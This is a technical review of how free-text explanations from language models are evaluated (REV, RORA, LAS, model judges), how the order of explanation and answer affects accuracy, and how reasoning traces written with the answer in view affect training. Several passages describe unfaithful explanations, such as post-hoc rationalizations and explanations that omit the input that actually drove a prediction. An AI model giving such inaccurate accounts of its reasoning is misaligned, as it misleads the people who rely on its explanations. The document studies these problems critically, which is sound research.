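On ECQA, REV and RORA both score the human explanations well above the restatements, while LAS scores the restatements higher. On StrategyQA, only RORA ranks the explanations correctly, and REV gives its highest score to the bare answer.

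### Agreement with people

Chen and colleagues had people rate explanations of 230 ECQA questions from four sources. People preferred the human explanations, followed by those from a model given the gold label, a model that predicted the label first, and a model that explained first. REV scores gave the same order, while LAS scores reversed the last two. This is weak evidence that REV is the better metric, because the REV scores for those two were close (0.584 and 0.560).

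They also scored 250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for gold labels. For 80% of them, the sign of the REV score agreed with people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the label. LAS was positive for only 35% of the explanations and zero for 56%. A zero doesn't show whether an explanation supports the label, because the evaluator may have predicted the label correctly without it.

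People rated four language models' explanations for StrategyQA questions on a scale from −1 to 3. The average rating was 2.69 for GPT-4, 2.32 for GPT-3.5, 1.16 for Llama 2 and 0.39 for Flan-T5. RORA ranked the models in the same order (0.283, 0.253, 0.100 and 0.061), while LAS ranked GPT-3.5 first and REV ranked Flan-T5 first. But a version of RORA with all three steps removed also matched the human order, so RORA's match doesn't show that correcting for leakage helped.

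The correlation with ratings of individual explanations was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. Yes-or-no questions are close to a worst case for REV. RORA's correlation is still modest, so it seems safer to use RORA to compare sets of explanations than to judge single ones.

### Separating the leak from the reason

RORA assumes that the leaking words are different from the informative ones. That holds for "The answer is True", which Jiang and colleagues added as a separate sentence. Removing leakage also lowered the score only slightly for the human explanations on StrategyQA, which are lists of facts. They scored 0.121 without the three steps and 0.115 with them.

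For GPT-4's explanations, the same steps lowered the score from 0.501 to 0.283. Some of that drop surely came from ignoring leakage, since GPT-4 had the answer when it wrote the explanations. Some may have come from ignoring reasoning, and we can't tell how much from the score. In the mushroom example, a small classifier could easily learn that "cold" goes with "refrigerator". RORA would then flag "cold", and its evaluator would learn to ignore the reason along with the answer. An explanation could therefore lose credit just because its reason is the usual one for that answer.

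Also, no value of λ removes all of the leak and nothing else. With λ above about 100, scores for every kind of explanation fell towards zero. At more moderate values, the ranking was stable, which matters most for comparisons.

The ECQA test is less informative about this than it looks. One human explanation already contains "The town Rio de Janeiro is known for disco", so adding "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" changes little. Joining the question and answer still scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E's human explanations. Jiang and colleagues did not report results for e-SNLI, where the wording of the explanations itself leaks the label.

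### What the evaluator knows already

Both measures need an evaluator that can follow an explanation but couldn't answer the question without it. If the evaluator is too weak, good explanations get low scores. The same human-written facts from StrategyQA scored 0.115 with a small T5 as the evaluator and 0.381 with DeBERTa, a stronger model.

A very strong evaluator has the opposite problem. *Chart-RVR* (2025) uses the uncorrected measure to score explanations of answers about charts, with a 72-billion-parameter model as the evaluator. On one popular dataset, explanations from every method made the evaluator less sure of the right answer. The paper suggests that the evaluator had partly memorized the dataset. Poché and colleagues found that their language-model simulators matched the gold labels of film reviews almost perfectly, whichever explanations they were given. Explanations helped most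 on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulators did worse without them.

One solution is to choose a weak evaluator on purpose. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models progressively longer parts of the reasoning written by 12 larger models, and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. To check for leakage, they repeated the analysis using only the parts before the correct answer first appeared. The larger models' rankings in the two analyses had an average correlation of 0.84. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models. Stopping before the answer appears is simpler than RORA's editing, but it only works for reasoning that is long enough to be useful when incomplete, and it doesn't remove answers that are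 implied but not stated.

This newer work applies usable information to other purposes. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) calculates how much each step of a model's reasoning reduces uncertainty about the right answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains models with a closely related reward, the log probability of the reference answer after the model's reasoning. Leakage is less of a concern there because the model has to find the answer itself and should get credit for stating it.

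### Why neither score measures faithfulness

REV and RORA train their evaluators on gold labels. The evaluators take only text as input and have no access to the model that wrote the explanation. If one model reasoned its way to "refrigerator" and another guessed it, but both wrote the same explanation, each metric would give the two explanations the same score.

REV doesn't track correctness either, because it can score an explanation against whatever label the model predicted. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning of two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA only 59%. Even nonsense can score well. When noise in the input made a model answer that a day of housework leads to backache, its explanation scored 1.33 despite ending "One cannot move forward if they are not able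 to do so."

Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy, which is sensible. Their claim that the combination offers "deeper insights into models' reasoning and prediction processes" goes too far, since the REV score would be the same even if the explanation had played no part in the prediction.

Testing faithfulness requires a target that depends on the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) both use the model's answers to related questions as that target. In the second paper, human participants are told to predict those answers rather than give their own. Scoring against gold labels would instead reward their own answers.

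### Language models as judges

REV and RORA are also inconvenient because they need several models. REV needs two trained evaluators for each dataset. RORA needs a classifier, an editing model and two evaluators, and Jiang and colleagues trained an evaluator on each kind of explanation they compared. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of datasets with usable information, but only in a preliminary check, because every dataset would have needed its own model. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) did use REV to show that its explanations helped a model rewrite negative thoughts.

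A large language model can rate explanations without the training that REV and RORA require. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) mentions this advantage but warns that such judges can hallucinate. *ACORN* (2024) compared judges with people on explanations of commonsense questions. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.900 with people's on whether an explanation supports the answer, but only 0.691 on whether it adds new information, where the best of the 12 models tested reached 0.714. The judges were less reliable on new information, which REV and RORA are meant to measure, though 0.7 is well above RORA's 0.36 on a different dataset.

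Whether a language model judge gives an explanation credit for restating the label depends largely on what researchers ask it. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), the judge rates explanations of whether a claim is true, and "informativeness" means new knowledge beyond the claim. The verdict isn't part of the claim, so this definition doesn't clearly rule out credit for restating the verdict. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is stricter. Its judge rates explanations of why one answer is better than another, and gives no credit for "Answer A is better" unless the explanation identifies the specific error in the other answer. This works because the researchers planted the errors and could tell the judge what to look for.

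Language-model judges are harder to check when no such key exists. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked language models whether highlighted passages from court documents were sufficient to explain an outcome. The better results showed only "fair" agreement with a legal expert, and even that was statistically unreliable with just 30 documents.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations of why a system denied a request. The researchers could check exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. When they asked three judges whether an explanation's reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely distinguished explanations that would lead to approval from those that wouldn't (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When they asked whether acting on the explanation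 would succeed, the AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers needed the exact check to know which judge to trust.

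## Explanation order in large language models

A single large language model now usually writes both the label and the explanation, and reversing their order takes only a small change to the prompt. The order affects accuracy, but neither order is always better. In experiments so far, models fine-tuned on explanations written with access to the gold label tend to be more accurate when they give the label first. Without that fine-tuning, the better order depends on the model and the kind of explanation it writes.

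### What each order allows

A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation can directly affect the label only if it comes before the label. If the label comes first, deleting everything after it would not change the prediction.

An explanation written second can still affect the label through training. The loss for one example is

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

and the same parameters determine both terms. Learning to write the explanation therefore changes the parameters that produce the label. A user who wants only the label can later stop the model before the explanation and keep whatever benefit the training gave.

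Explanations in a prompt's worked examples can also influence the label, because the model reads them before it writes a new label, whether it writes its own explanation before or after that label.

### The 2021 case for predicting first

Jang and Lukasiewicz argued for predicting first because it copes better with scarce explanations and avoids train-test mismatch.

Models that predicted the label first were more accurate than those that explained first, even when every training example had an explanation. The gap was 1.6 points on e-SNLI, 9.1 on three-choice CoS-E and 10.8 on the five-choice version. Jang and Lukasiewicz concluded that the language models of the time "hardly exploit the benefits of explanations for decision making".

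The researchers also saw an advantage in being able to request an explanation for any label. In one e-SNLI pair, a person is painting an image of a woman, and the hypothesis is that a woman paints a portrait of a person. The gold label is neutral, but the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "A portrait is an image." Given the gold label, the explainer generated "Not all images are a portrait." The researchers took such cases as a sign that the error came from the predictor rather than the explainer. But the second explanation leaves out the better reason for the neutral label, which is that the painter may not be a woman. The explainer seems to have filled in a template for whichever label it received.

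Neither of their main arguments applies in the same way to a large model. Explanations are no longer scarce, because language models can write them. A model that is only prompted hasn't learned to rely on human explanations, so the mismatch is smaller. Fine-tuning on gold-conditioned explanations can bring the mismatch back.

### The same explanations in both positions

The cleanest test of explanation order comes from Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They used two models that read images and text, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning example has two versions, with the same explanation before the answer in one and after it in the other, so the explanation's content can't account for any difference between the orders. The training objective adds the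 losses for both orders, which suggests that one model learned both. If so, any remaining difference comes from what the model has already written when it answers.

They tested the models on three tasks. The first is the photo version of e-SNLI. The second, A-OKVQA, has multiple-choice questions about photos that require outside knowledge to answer. In the third, Winoground, models match images with captions that use the same words in different orders.

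The training explanations leak a lot of information about the labels. For e-SNLI, Qwen wrote explanations from the gold labels, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct label when placed before it. For A-OKVQA, they used human explanations, and both models could infer the answer from these almost every time.

The table shows their average results for each task. The e-SNLI figures are F1 scores averaged over the three labels, and the others are accuracies. Each pair of numbers gives the result for explaining first, then the result for answering first.

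| Model | e-SNLI photos | A-OKVQA | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted only | 71.9 / 62.6 | 85.8 / 87.1 | 71.3 / 72.1 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 80.6 / 83.0 | 85.9 / 87.2 | 68.0 / 70.8 |
| LLaVA, prompted only | 46.6 / 51.4 | 76.0 / 76.0 | 37.1 / 46.7 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 77.2 / 80.8 | 78.5 / 78.5 | 53.8 / 53.9 |

After fine-tuning, answering first was better than explaining first or about equal in every case. On e-SNLI, fine-tuning turned Qwen's 9-point advantage from explaining first into a 2-point disadvantage. We would expect this from train-test mismatch, and Su and colleagues' dementia experiment had a similar result.

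Before fine-tuning, Qwen's advantage from explaining first on e-SNLI came almost entirely from contradictions, where its F1 score was 79.2 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. Writing a sentence about the photo may have helped it notice the conflict. Fine-tuning raised the answer-first score for contradictions to 88.4, so the model no longer needed to write an explanation first to recognize them. No model was fine-tuned on labels alone, so it isn't clear whether the explanations in the training data contributed to this improvement.

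Liang and colleagues suggest that order matters more on hard questions, but the evidence for this on A-OKVQA is thin. Qwen scored 80.0% on the hard questions when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first. There were only 70 such questions, so the difference is three answers.

On Winoground, explanation order changed Qwen's bias more than its overall accuracy. When choosing between two images for a caption, the prompted model picked the second image about 70% of the time if it answered first, but picked the first image about 58% of the time if it explained first. This assumes it always picked one of the two. Formatting also affects the prompted results, because explaining first led to more answers that the researchers' software couldn't read, including "None of the options provided".

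The researchers also measured how often a model gave the same answer in both orders, and treated high agreement as a sign of faithful explanations. This reasoning seems backwards, because if a written explanation helps to determine the answer, moving it after the answer should sometimes change the answer. A model whose answers didn't depend on its explanations would have perfect agreement. On one Winoground subtask, LLaVA's answers agreed 98.7% of the time and were right 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always chose the first image.

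### GPT-4 and quoted evidence

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) compared the two orders in larger models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning. The explanations were quotations from a document instead of free text. Each prompt included two worked examples per label, and each dataset had 300 test items.

| Task | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotes first | Gemini, label first | Gemini, quotes first |
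|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Personal attacks (WikiAttack) | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Health claims (HealthFC) | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

GPT-4 was more accurate with the label first on four of the five datasets, and the difference was significant on three of those: MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. The researchers found no significant difference for Gemini. They write in their introduction that order does not matter, which fits Gemini's results better than GPT-4's.

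The exception for GPT-4, its result on Evidence Inference, is doubtful. When GPT-4 quoted first, it failed to produce a valid quotation for 40% of the items in that dataset, and by the published counts, the 88.8% covers only the remaining 179. The items it failed on may well have been harder.

Quoting first may also push a model towards labels that require evidence. On SciFact, some claims have no relevant evidence in the document, so the model should quote nothing. When GPT-4 quoted first and got the label wrong, its quotations included most of the passages that people had marked (recall 0.75), but most of what it quoted was unmarked (precision 0.12). Having quoted something, it may have been less likely to conclude that there was no evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, since predicting first also did better on MultiRC, where every item has evidence.

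These results seem to conflict with Qwen's gain from explaining first on e-SNLI. The type of explanation could account for some of the difference, since free text can state an intermediate conclusion, such as that the photo and the hypothesis can't both be true, while a quotation only repeats part of the input. But LLaVA also wrote free text and did worse when it explained first, so the model matters too. Perhaps a weaker model writes more misleading explanations. No experiment here varied the type of explanation while holding the model and task fixed.

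### Can an explanation help if it comes second?

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether training models to explain their labels made them rely less on shortcuts, such as associating "sleeping" with contradiction. They trained over 700 models of six types, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The models always wrote the label first, so the explanations could affect it only through training.

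On natural language inference, explanations tended to help when training data were scarce and hurt when data were plentiful. One test used only SNLI pairs on which shortcuts give the wrong label. With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the accuracy of the smaller BART model on these pairs by 1.4 points, but they lowered it by 4.5 points with 10,000 examples and by 2.8 points with 100,000. Larger models usually benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed, possibly because that dataset has far fewer shortcuts. The researchers identified 43 in it, compared with 3,496 in SNLI.

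One possible reason for such gains is *regularization*, anything in training that discourages a model from memorizing its examples. Producing extra text could do this even if the text were uninformative. Ross and colleagues tested this idea by pairing each example with an explanation written for a different one. With 1,000 examples, real explanations raised the larger BART model's accuracy on the shortcut-resistant pairs by 2.0 points, while mismatched ones lowered it by 2.5. Content also mattered on the commonsense questions, where explanations of why the right answer is right raised accuracy by 2.2 points and explanations of why the others are wrong lowered it by 4.1.

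Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found more support for regularization. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three other language models supplied the training scores and explanations. Across six datasets and three qualities, all 18 models trained with explanations had a lower test loss than those trained on scores alone.

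A control condition replaced the explanations with random words. The table gives the average squared error for naturalness over seven test sets, after one pass through the training data.

| Text added to the score in training | Average squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | – |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
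| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Meaningless text gave about a fifth of the gain and helped on only four of the seven test sets. Regularization therefore seems to account for a fairly small part of the gain, unless the effect of relevant vocabulary also counts as regularization. About half the gain required real, coherent explanations.

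Even the part due to random words may simply come from the model learning the scores more slowly. If the training loss is an average over all the words in the output, as is common, adding a long explanation gives the score much less weight, so the model learns the scores more slowly and has less opportunity to overfit them. Shah and colleagues used one learning rate for every model. Training on scores alone with a lower learning rate would test whether this is the cause.

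That could also help reconcile the two studies. Ross and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for models with and without explanations, and stopped training when validation accuracy stopped improving, so their baseline had less overfitting that extra text could prevent. Their control also differed, because a mismatched explanation often contains a template for the wrong label, whereas random words don't support any label.

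Shah and colleagues don't specify whether the score or the explanation came first in their training text, so their study can't settle the question of order. They found that models trained with explanations were more uncertain in their later layers and more confident in the final one, and they interpret this as more thorough deliberation. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to write sentences spreads probability over more words than one trained to write a single number.

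### Predicting before and after the explanation

Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, avoid choosing an order by making two predictions, one before the explanation and one after it. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added a small classifier that takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt as input and outputs a probability. The model then writes an explanation followed by its own label. Because the classifier runs before the explanation is written, the explanations can affect it only through training, where the loss is the sum of the classifier's loss and the text loss.

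The explanations came from another model that did not see the correct label. It had up to five attempts at each example, and the researchers kept the first explanation that led to the correct label. They discarded examples where every attempt failed. This procedure avoids asking a model to invent reasons for an outcome that the input can't predict, such as a healthy patient dying in a car crash on the way home from hospital. But it also removes difficult examples, many of them from the rarer class.

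CLSGen predicted death within 30 days of leaving hospital with an AUC of 0.859, against 0.746 for the best prompting method. A much smaller conventional network, trained only on the labels, scored 0.858. CLSGen beat both on the other two tasks. The comparison doesn't include Llama fine-tuned on labels alone, so these results don't show whether learning to explain made the classifier more accurate. The clearer benefit of learning to explain was that the model kept its ability to write. When the researchers trained the model only to classify, its text eventually degenerated into strings such as "Pom Pom Pom".

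The classifier's prediction and the written label didn't always match. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.61 on both mortality tasks and 0.87 on judging clinical claims. A doctor could therefore see a low probability of death next to an explanation of why the patient is likely to die. A language model that saw only the explanation could infer the label written after it more than 95% of the time. Yoon and colleagues count this as consistency between the explanation and the label, but it is also label leakage, and it doesn't connect the explanation to the classifier's probability.

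### Order and faithfulness

An explanation written before the label can influence the label, but it may still be inaccurate. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *causally* faithful if the prediction depends on it, which is possible only if the explanation comes first. It is *explanatorily* faithful if it correctly describes what led to the prediction, which is possible in either order.

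They tested the second property in 75 models, running each in both orders on e-SNLI and two sets of commonsense problems. Like Cheah and colleagues, they checked whether explanations mention inserted words that change the answer. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" changed a 72-billion-parameter model's prediction from neutral to entailment. The new explanation was that a man sweeping the ground must be outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish".

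A model can do well on some versions of this test by mentioning everything, so the researchers asked for explanations of five lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length, they compared how often the explanations mentioned insertions that changed the answer with how often they mentioned ones that didn't. They combined these rates into a score from 0.5 to 1, where 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which insertions mattered. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. The scores are averages over both orders, so the trend with size is not evidence for either order.

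Order did affect confidence. When models explained first, their label probabilities tended to be closer to 0 or 1, and fewer insertions had an intermediate effect. The explanation had usually determined the label before the model wrote it, much as a leaking explanation reveals the label to an outside reader.

Siegel and colleagues caution that their tasks mostly have one natural solution. A capable model may use the same reasons people find convincing, so its explanations can be accurate just because it has learned to sound plausible. They expect tasks to be a harder test when people would object to the model's real reasons.

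## Reasoning traces written with the answer in view

Language models now learn to reason partly from reasoning written by other models or by earlier versions of themselves. Problems with known answers are plentiful but written reasoning is scarce, so researchers often show a model the answer and have it write the steps that lead to it. These steps are gold-conditioned explanations, usually much longer than those in e-SNLI and CoS-E. A model trained on them still has to reason without the answer when it is used.

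### STaR: a hint that disappears

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write most of its own training data. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and ten worked examples for the five-choice commonsense questions. Each round went as follows:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
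2. The model retries the questions it got wrong, this time with the word "CORRECT" next to the right choice. The researchers again keep only the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. They delete the hint, as if the model had found the reasoning by itself.
4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept, and use the result in the next round.

Without the hint, the model can learn only from questions it already solves, so it stops improving once it solves no new ones. The researchers call the hinted step rationalization, following Rajani and colleagues. This step needs the answer only during training.

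On the commonsense questions, GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. The last gain is about 45 of 1,221 questions, and some of that gain may be luck, since the researchers report the best result for each version. On school mathematics problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, or about eight questions, and the hinted version also trained for ten extra rounds. Hints made the clearest difference on addition problems. After a single round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of mastering one length before the next.

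Zelikman and colleagues leave open when and why the hints improve learning. They also warn that checking the final answer is a poor way to filter out bad reasoning when guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions.

The filter should be even weaker for hinted reasoning, since the model can copy the answer from the hint. But GPT-J often failed to do so. The final model's training data included unaided reasoning for 78.2% of the questions and hinted reasoning for another 8.5%. So even with the right choice marked, the model missed about three fifths of the questions it couldn't solve alone.

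Copying became a problem when the researchers left some hints in the training examples, because the model learned that the final answer always matched the hint. One question was where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station". The reasoning would pass the filter because its conclusion matches the recorded answer, even though it supports a different choice.

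### Conditioning on an answer is not the same as justifying it

In principle, using the answer to select reasoning need not produce anything a model couldn't have written alone. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasoning. Bayes' rule gives

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)

The denominator is the same for every R, so sampling from the left-hand side would give reasoning that the model might have written anyway, weighted by how likely it is to lead to the answer. If a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts, an ideal answer-conditioned trace would look like one of those five. Step 1 of STaR gets close to this by discarding failed attempts.

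When the prompt includes the answer, the model tends to write a justification for it, as people do when they already know the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use answers in prompts to train a test model that deliberately reasons after the fact. This tendency may also explain why Lee and colleagues found that telling the model to argue towards the answer did more harm than showing it the answer.

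Zelikman and colleagues hoped that searching P(R | Q, A) would yield better reasoning than searching P(R | Q). Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, worry more about the difference between the two distributions. A student model trained on traces drawn from P(R | Q, A) has to produce its own from P(R | Q). This is the train-test mismatch from the first section, with whole chains of reasoning in place of single sentences.

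### Three measures of dependence on the answer

In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a question and a finished answer and writes reasoning to connect them. Peng and colleagues took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Another model, Qwen3-Max, wrote the answers, which were complete responses rather than labels from a fixed list. The researchers used three measures of how much the reasoning depended on the answer.

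*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the reasoning. Words from the question don't count, and rare words count for more. Like earlier tests based on word matching, it misses implied answers.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much the answer helps to predict the reasoning. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the entropy H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the score is the average fall in entropy when the answer is visible:

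trajectory anchoring = average over positions t of [ H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t) ]

If the entropy at one position were 2.0 without the answer and 1.5 with it, that position would contribute 0.5. To save computation, Peng and colleagues check only five positions in each trace.

*Probabilistic anchoring* works in the other direction, measuring how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. If ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, then

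probabilistic anchoring = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ]

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. If ℓ were −2.0 without the reasoning and −1.5 with it, the score would be 0.25, because the reasoning removes a quarter of the uncertainty.

This is close to the usual test for label leakage, except that the reader also has the question. Peng and colleagues accept that sound reasoning also raises the score, but unlike RORA, they don't try to separate its effect from that of leakage.

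### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tried two prompts that tell the model not to give the answer away. One repeats the instruction three times, and a stronger one threatens punishment "by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. The table compares both with an ordinary prompt and with their own method, which has the model plan a skeleton first. A score of 0 is roughly the level of reasoning written without seeing the answer, and 50 is about the middle of the four methods.

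| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Both instructions slightly reduced word overlap, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to as much as 52.7. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They hypothesize that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, but they have not yet looked inside the model for evidence.

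A more mundane explanation is also possible. Trajectory anchoring is the difference between two entropies, so it also rises when the text becomes harder to predict *without* the answer. Reasoning written to avoid mentioning the answer could easily be harder to follow for a reader who doesn't know it.

The increase is also fragile. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the stronger instruction raised the score only from 49.6 to 50.4. In an earlier version of the work, a different measure seemed to show the same effect, but the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers recalibrated the measure, and they replaced it. It seems safe to conclude that telling a model to hide the answer doesn't make its reasoning much less dependent on the answer. It is less certain that the instruction makes the dependence worse.

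### A skeleton between the answer and the reasoning

In Peng and colleagues' alternative, the model first writes a skeleton, which is a numbered list of operations without their results. Each line starts with one of eight tags, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", followed by a short description such as "calculate the ratio" (not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full reasoning by following the skeleton. It can see the answer in both steps, but in the second step the skeleton also guides what it writes. All three scores fell with this method.

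The researchers also derive a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal. A choice among eight tags carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten tags carry at most 30 bits, plus whatever the length of the list and the descriptions reveal. That is little compared with what a response of several paragraphs can carry. The limit would offer no protection in a classification task, where a single tag could reveal which of three labels is correct (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits). As Peng and colleagues point out, the limit doesn't cover the second step, where the answer can still influence the reasoning directly.

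Models given only the prompt often left out tags or put results in the skeleton. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a large model on examples of skeletons and reasoning, then used it to write 100,000 traces for training smaller models. The examples came from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, so any improvement from this version may be partly due to better source material.

### What training on the traces cost

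Peng and colleagues tested whether traces with lower anchoring make better training data by fine-tuning several models on 100,000 traces from each method. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models on AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Training traces | AIME, Qwen3-8B | AIME, Qwen3-32B | GPQA, Qwen3-8B | GPQA, Qwen3-32B |
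|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.0% | 73.3% | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary prompt | 33.3% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 60.6% |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0% | 52.5% | 51.0% | 60.1% |
| Told more forcefully | 33.3% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 61.1% |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 40.0% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 62.7% |
| Skeleton, from the fine-tuned model | 44.2% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 65.2% |

Training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 70.0% to 33.3%. The best remedy raised it to 44.2%, recovering about 30% of the loss. The researchers take the drop as a sign that such traces teach the model to reason in a harmful way, confidently and linearly, with little exploration.

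But the training data also contained no mathematics of comparable difficulty, and fine-tuning on general chat questions could weaken a model's mathematical skill however the traces were written. The length of the traces may matter too. Those that Peng and colleagues measured averaged fewer than 400 tokens, whereas Qwen3 models wrote about 18,000 per competition problem in tests by Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. If the training traces were about as short as the ones Peng and colleagues measured, they could have taught Qwen3-8B to stop thinking too soon.

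Separating these causes would take a model trained on the same questions with reasoning written *without* the answer. Peng and colleagues report no such control for AIME. The closest is a smaller experiment with 16,000 questions, which they scored on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests:

| Training traces | Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | Kimi2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 45.2 | 37.8 |
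| Best of three written without the answer | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Written with the answer, ordinary prompt | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Skeleton, from the fine-tuned model | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Here, training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces lowered scores by one to four points compared with training on traces written without the answer. ArenaHard is scored more leniently than AIME, so the loss in mathematics could well be larger. Still, this comparison gives little reason to attribute most of the 37-point drop to the visible answer. The skeleton results also suggest that answer-conditioned reasoning can be better training data than reasoning written without the answer.

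The measures predict performance only loosely. Traces written under instructions to hide the answer had higher trajectory anchoring, yet all four student models did better on ArenaHard when trained on them than when trained on ordinary traces. All four did worse on a test of following instructions through long conversations.

### Self-distillation: guidance without a written explanation

On-policy self-distillation passes on answer information without any written explanation. It uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher, a frozen copy, also sees the correct answer or a worked solution. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the procedure, which works roughly like this:

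1. The student writes an attempt at the problem, often limited to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher processes that attempt and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. It writes no text of its own.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student to bring them closer.

The gap at one position is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

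D = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log [ p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) ]

Suppose the student has written "so the total comes to" and gives "12" a probability of 30%. The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives "12" a probability of 90%. Training raises the student's probability for "12" at that point, although nobody has written out why the total is 12. The answer reaches the student through many small corrections like this one to its own text.

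Self-distillation compares predictions made with and without the answer, as Peng and colleagues do for trajectory anchoring. They treat a large difference as a warning sign, whereas in self-distillation the difference is what the model is trained to learn.

Bayes' rule shows why that could work. For an ideal model,

p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) = P(A | Q, attempt so far, v) / P(A | Q, attempt so far)

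so the teacher would favor exactly those tokens that make the correct answer more likely. If the student had just made a mistake, "wait" should become more probable, because going back would improve its chances.

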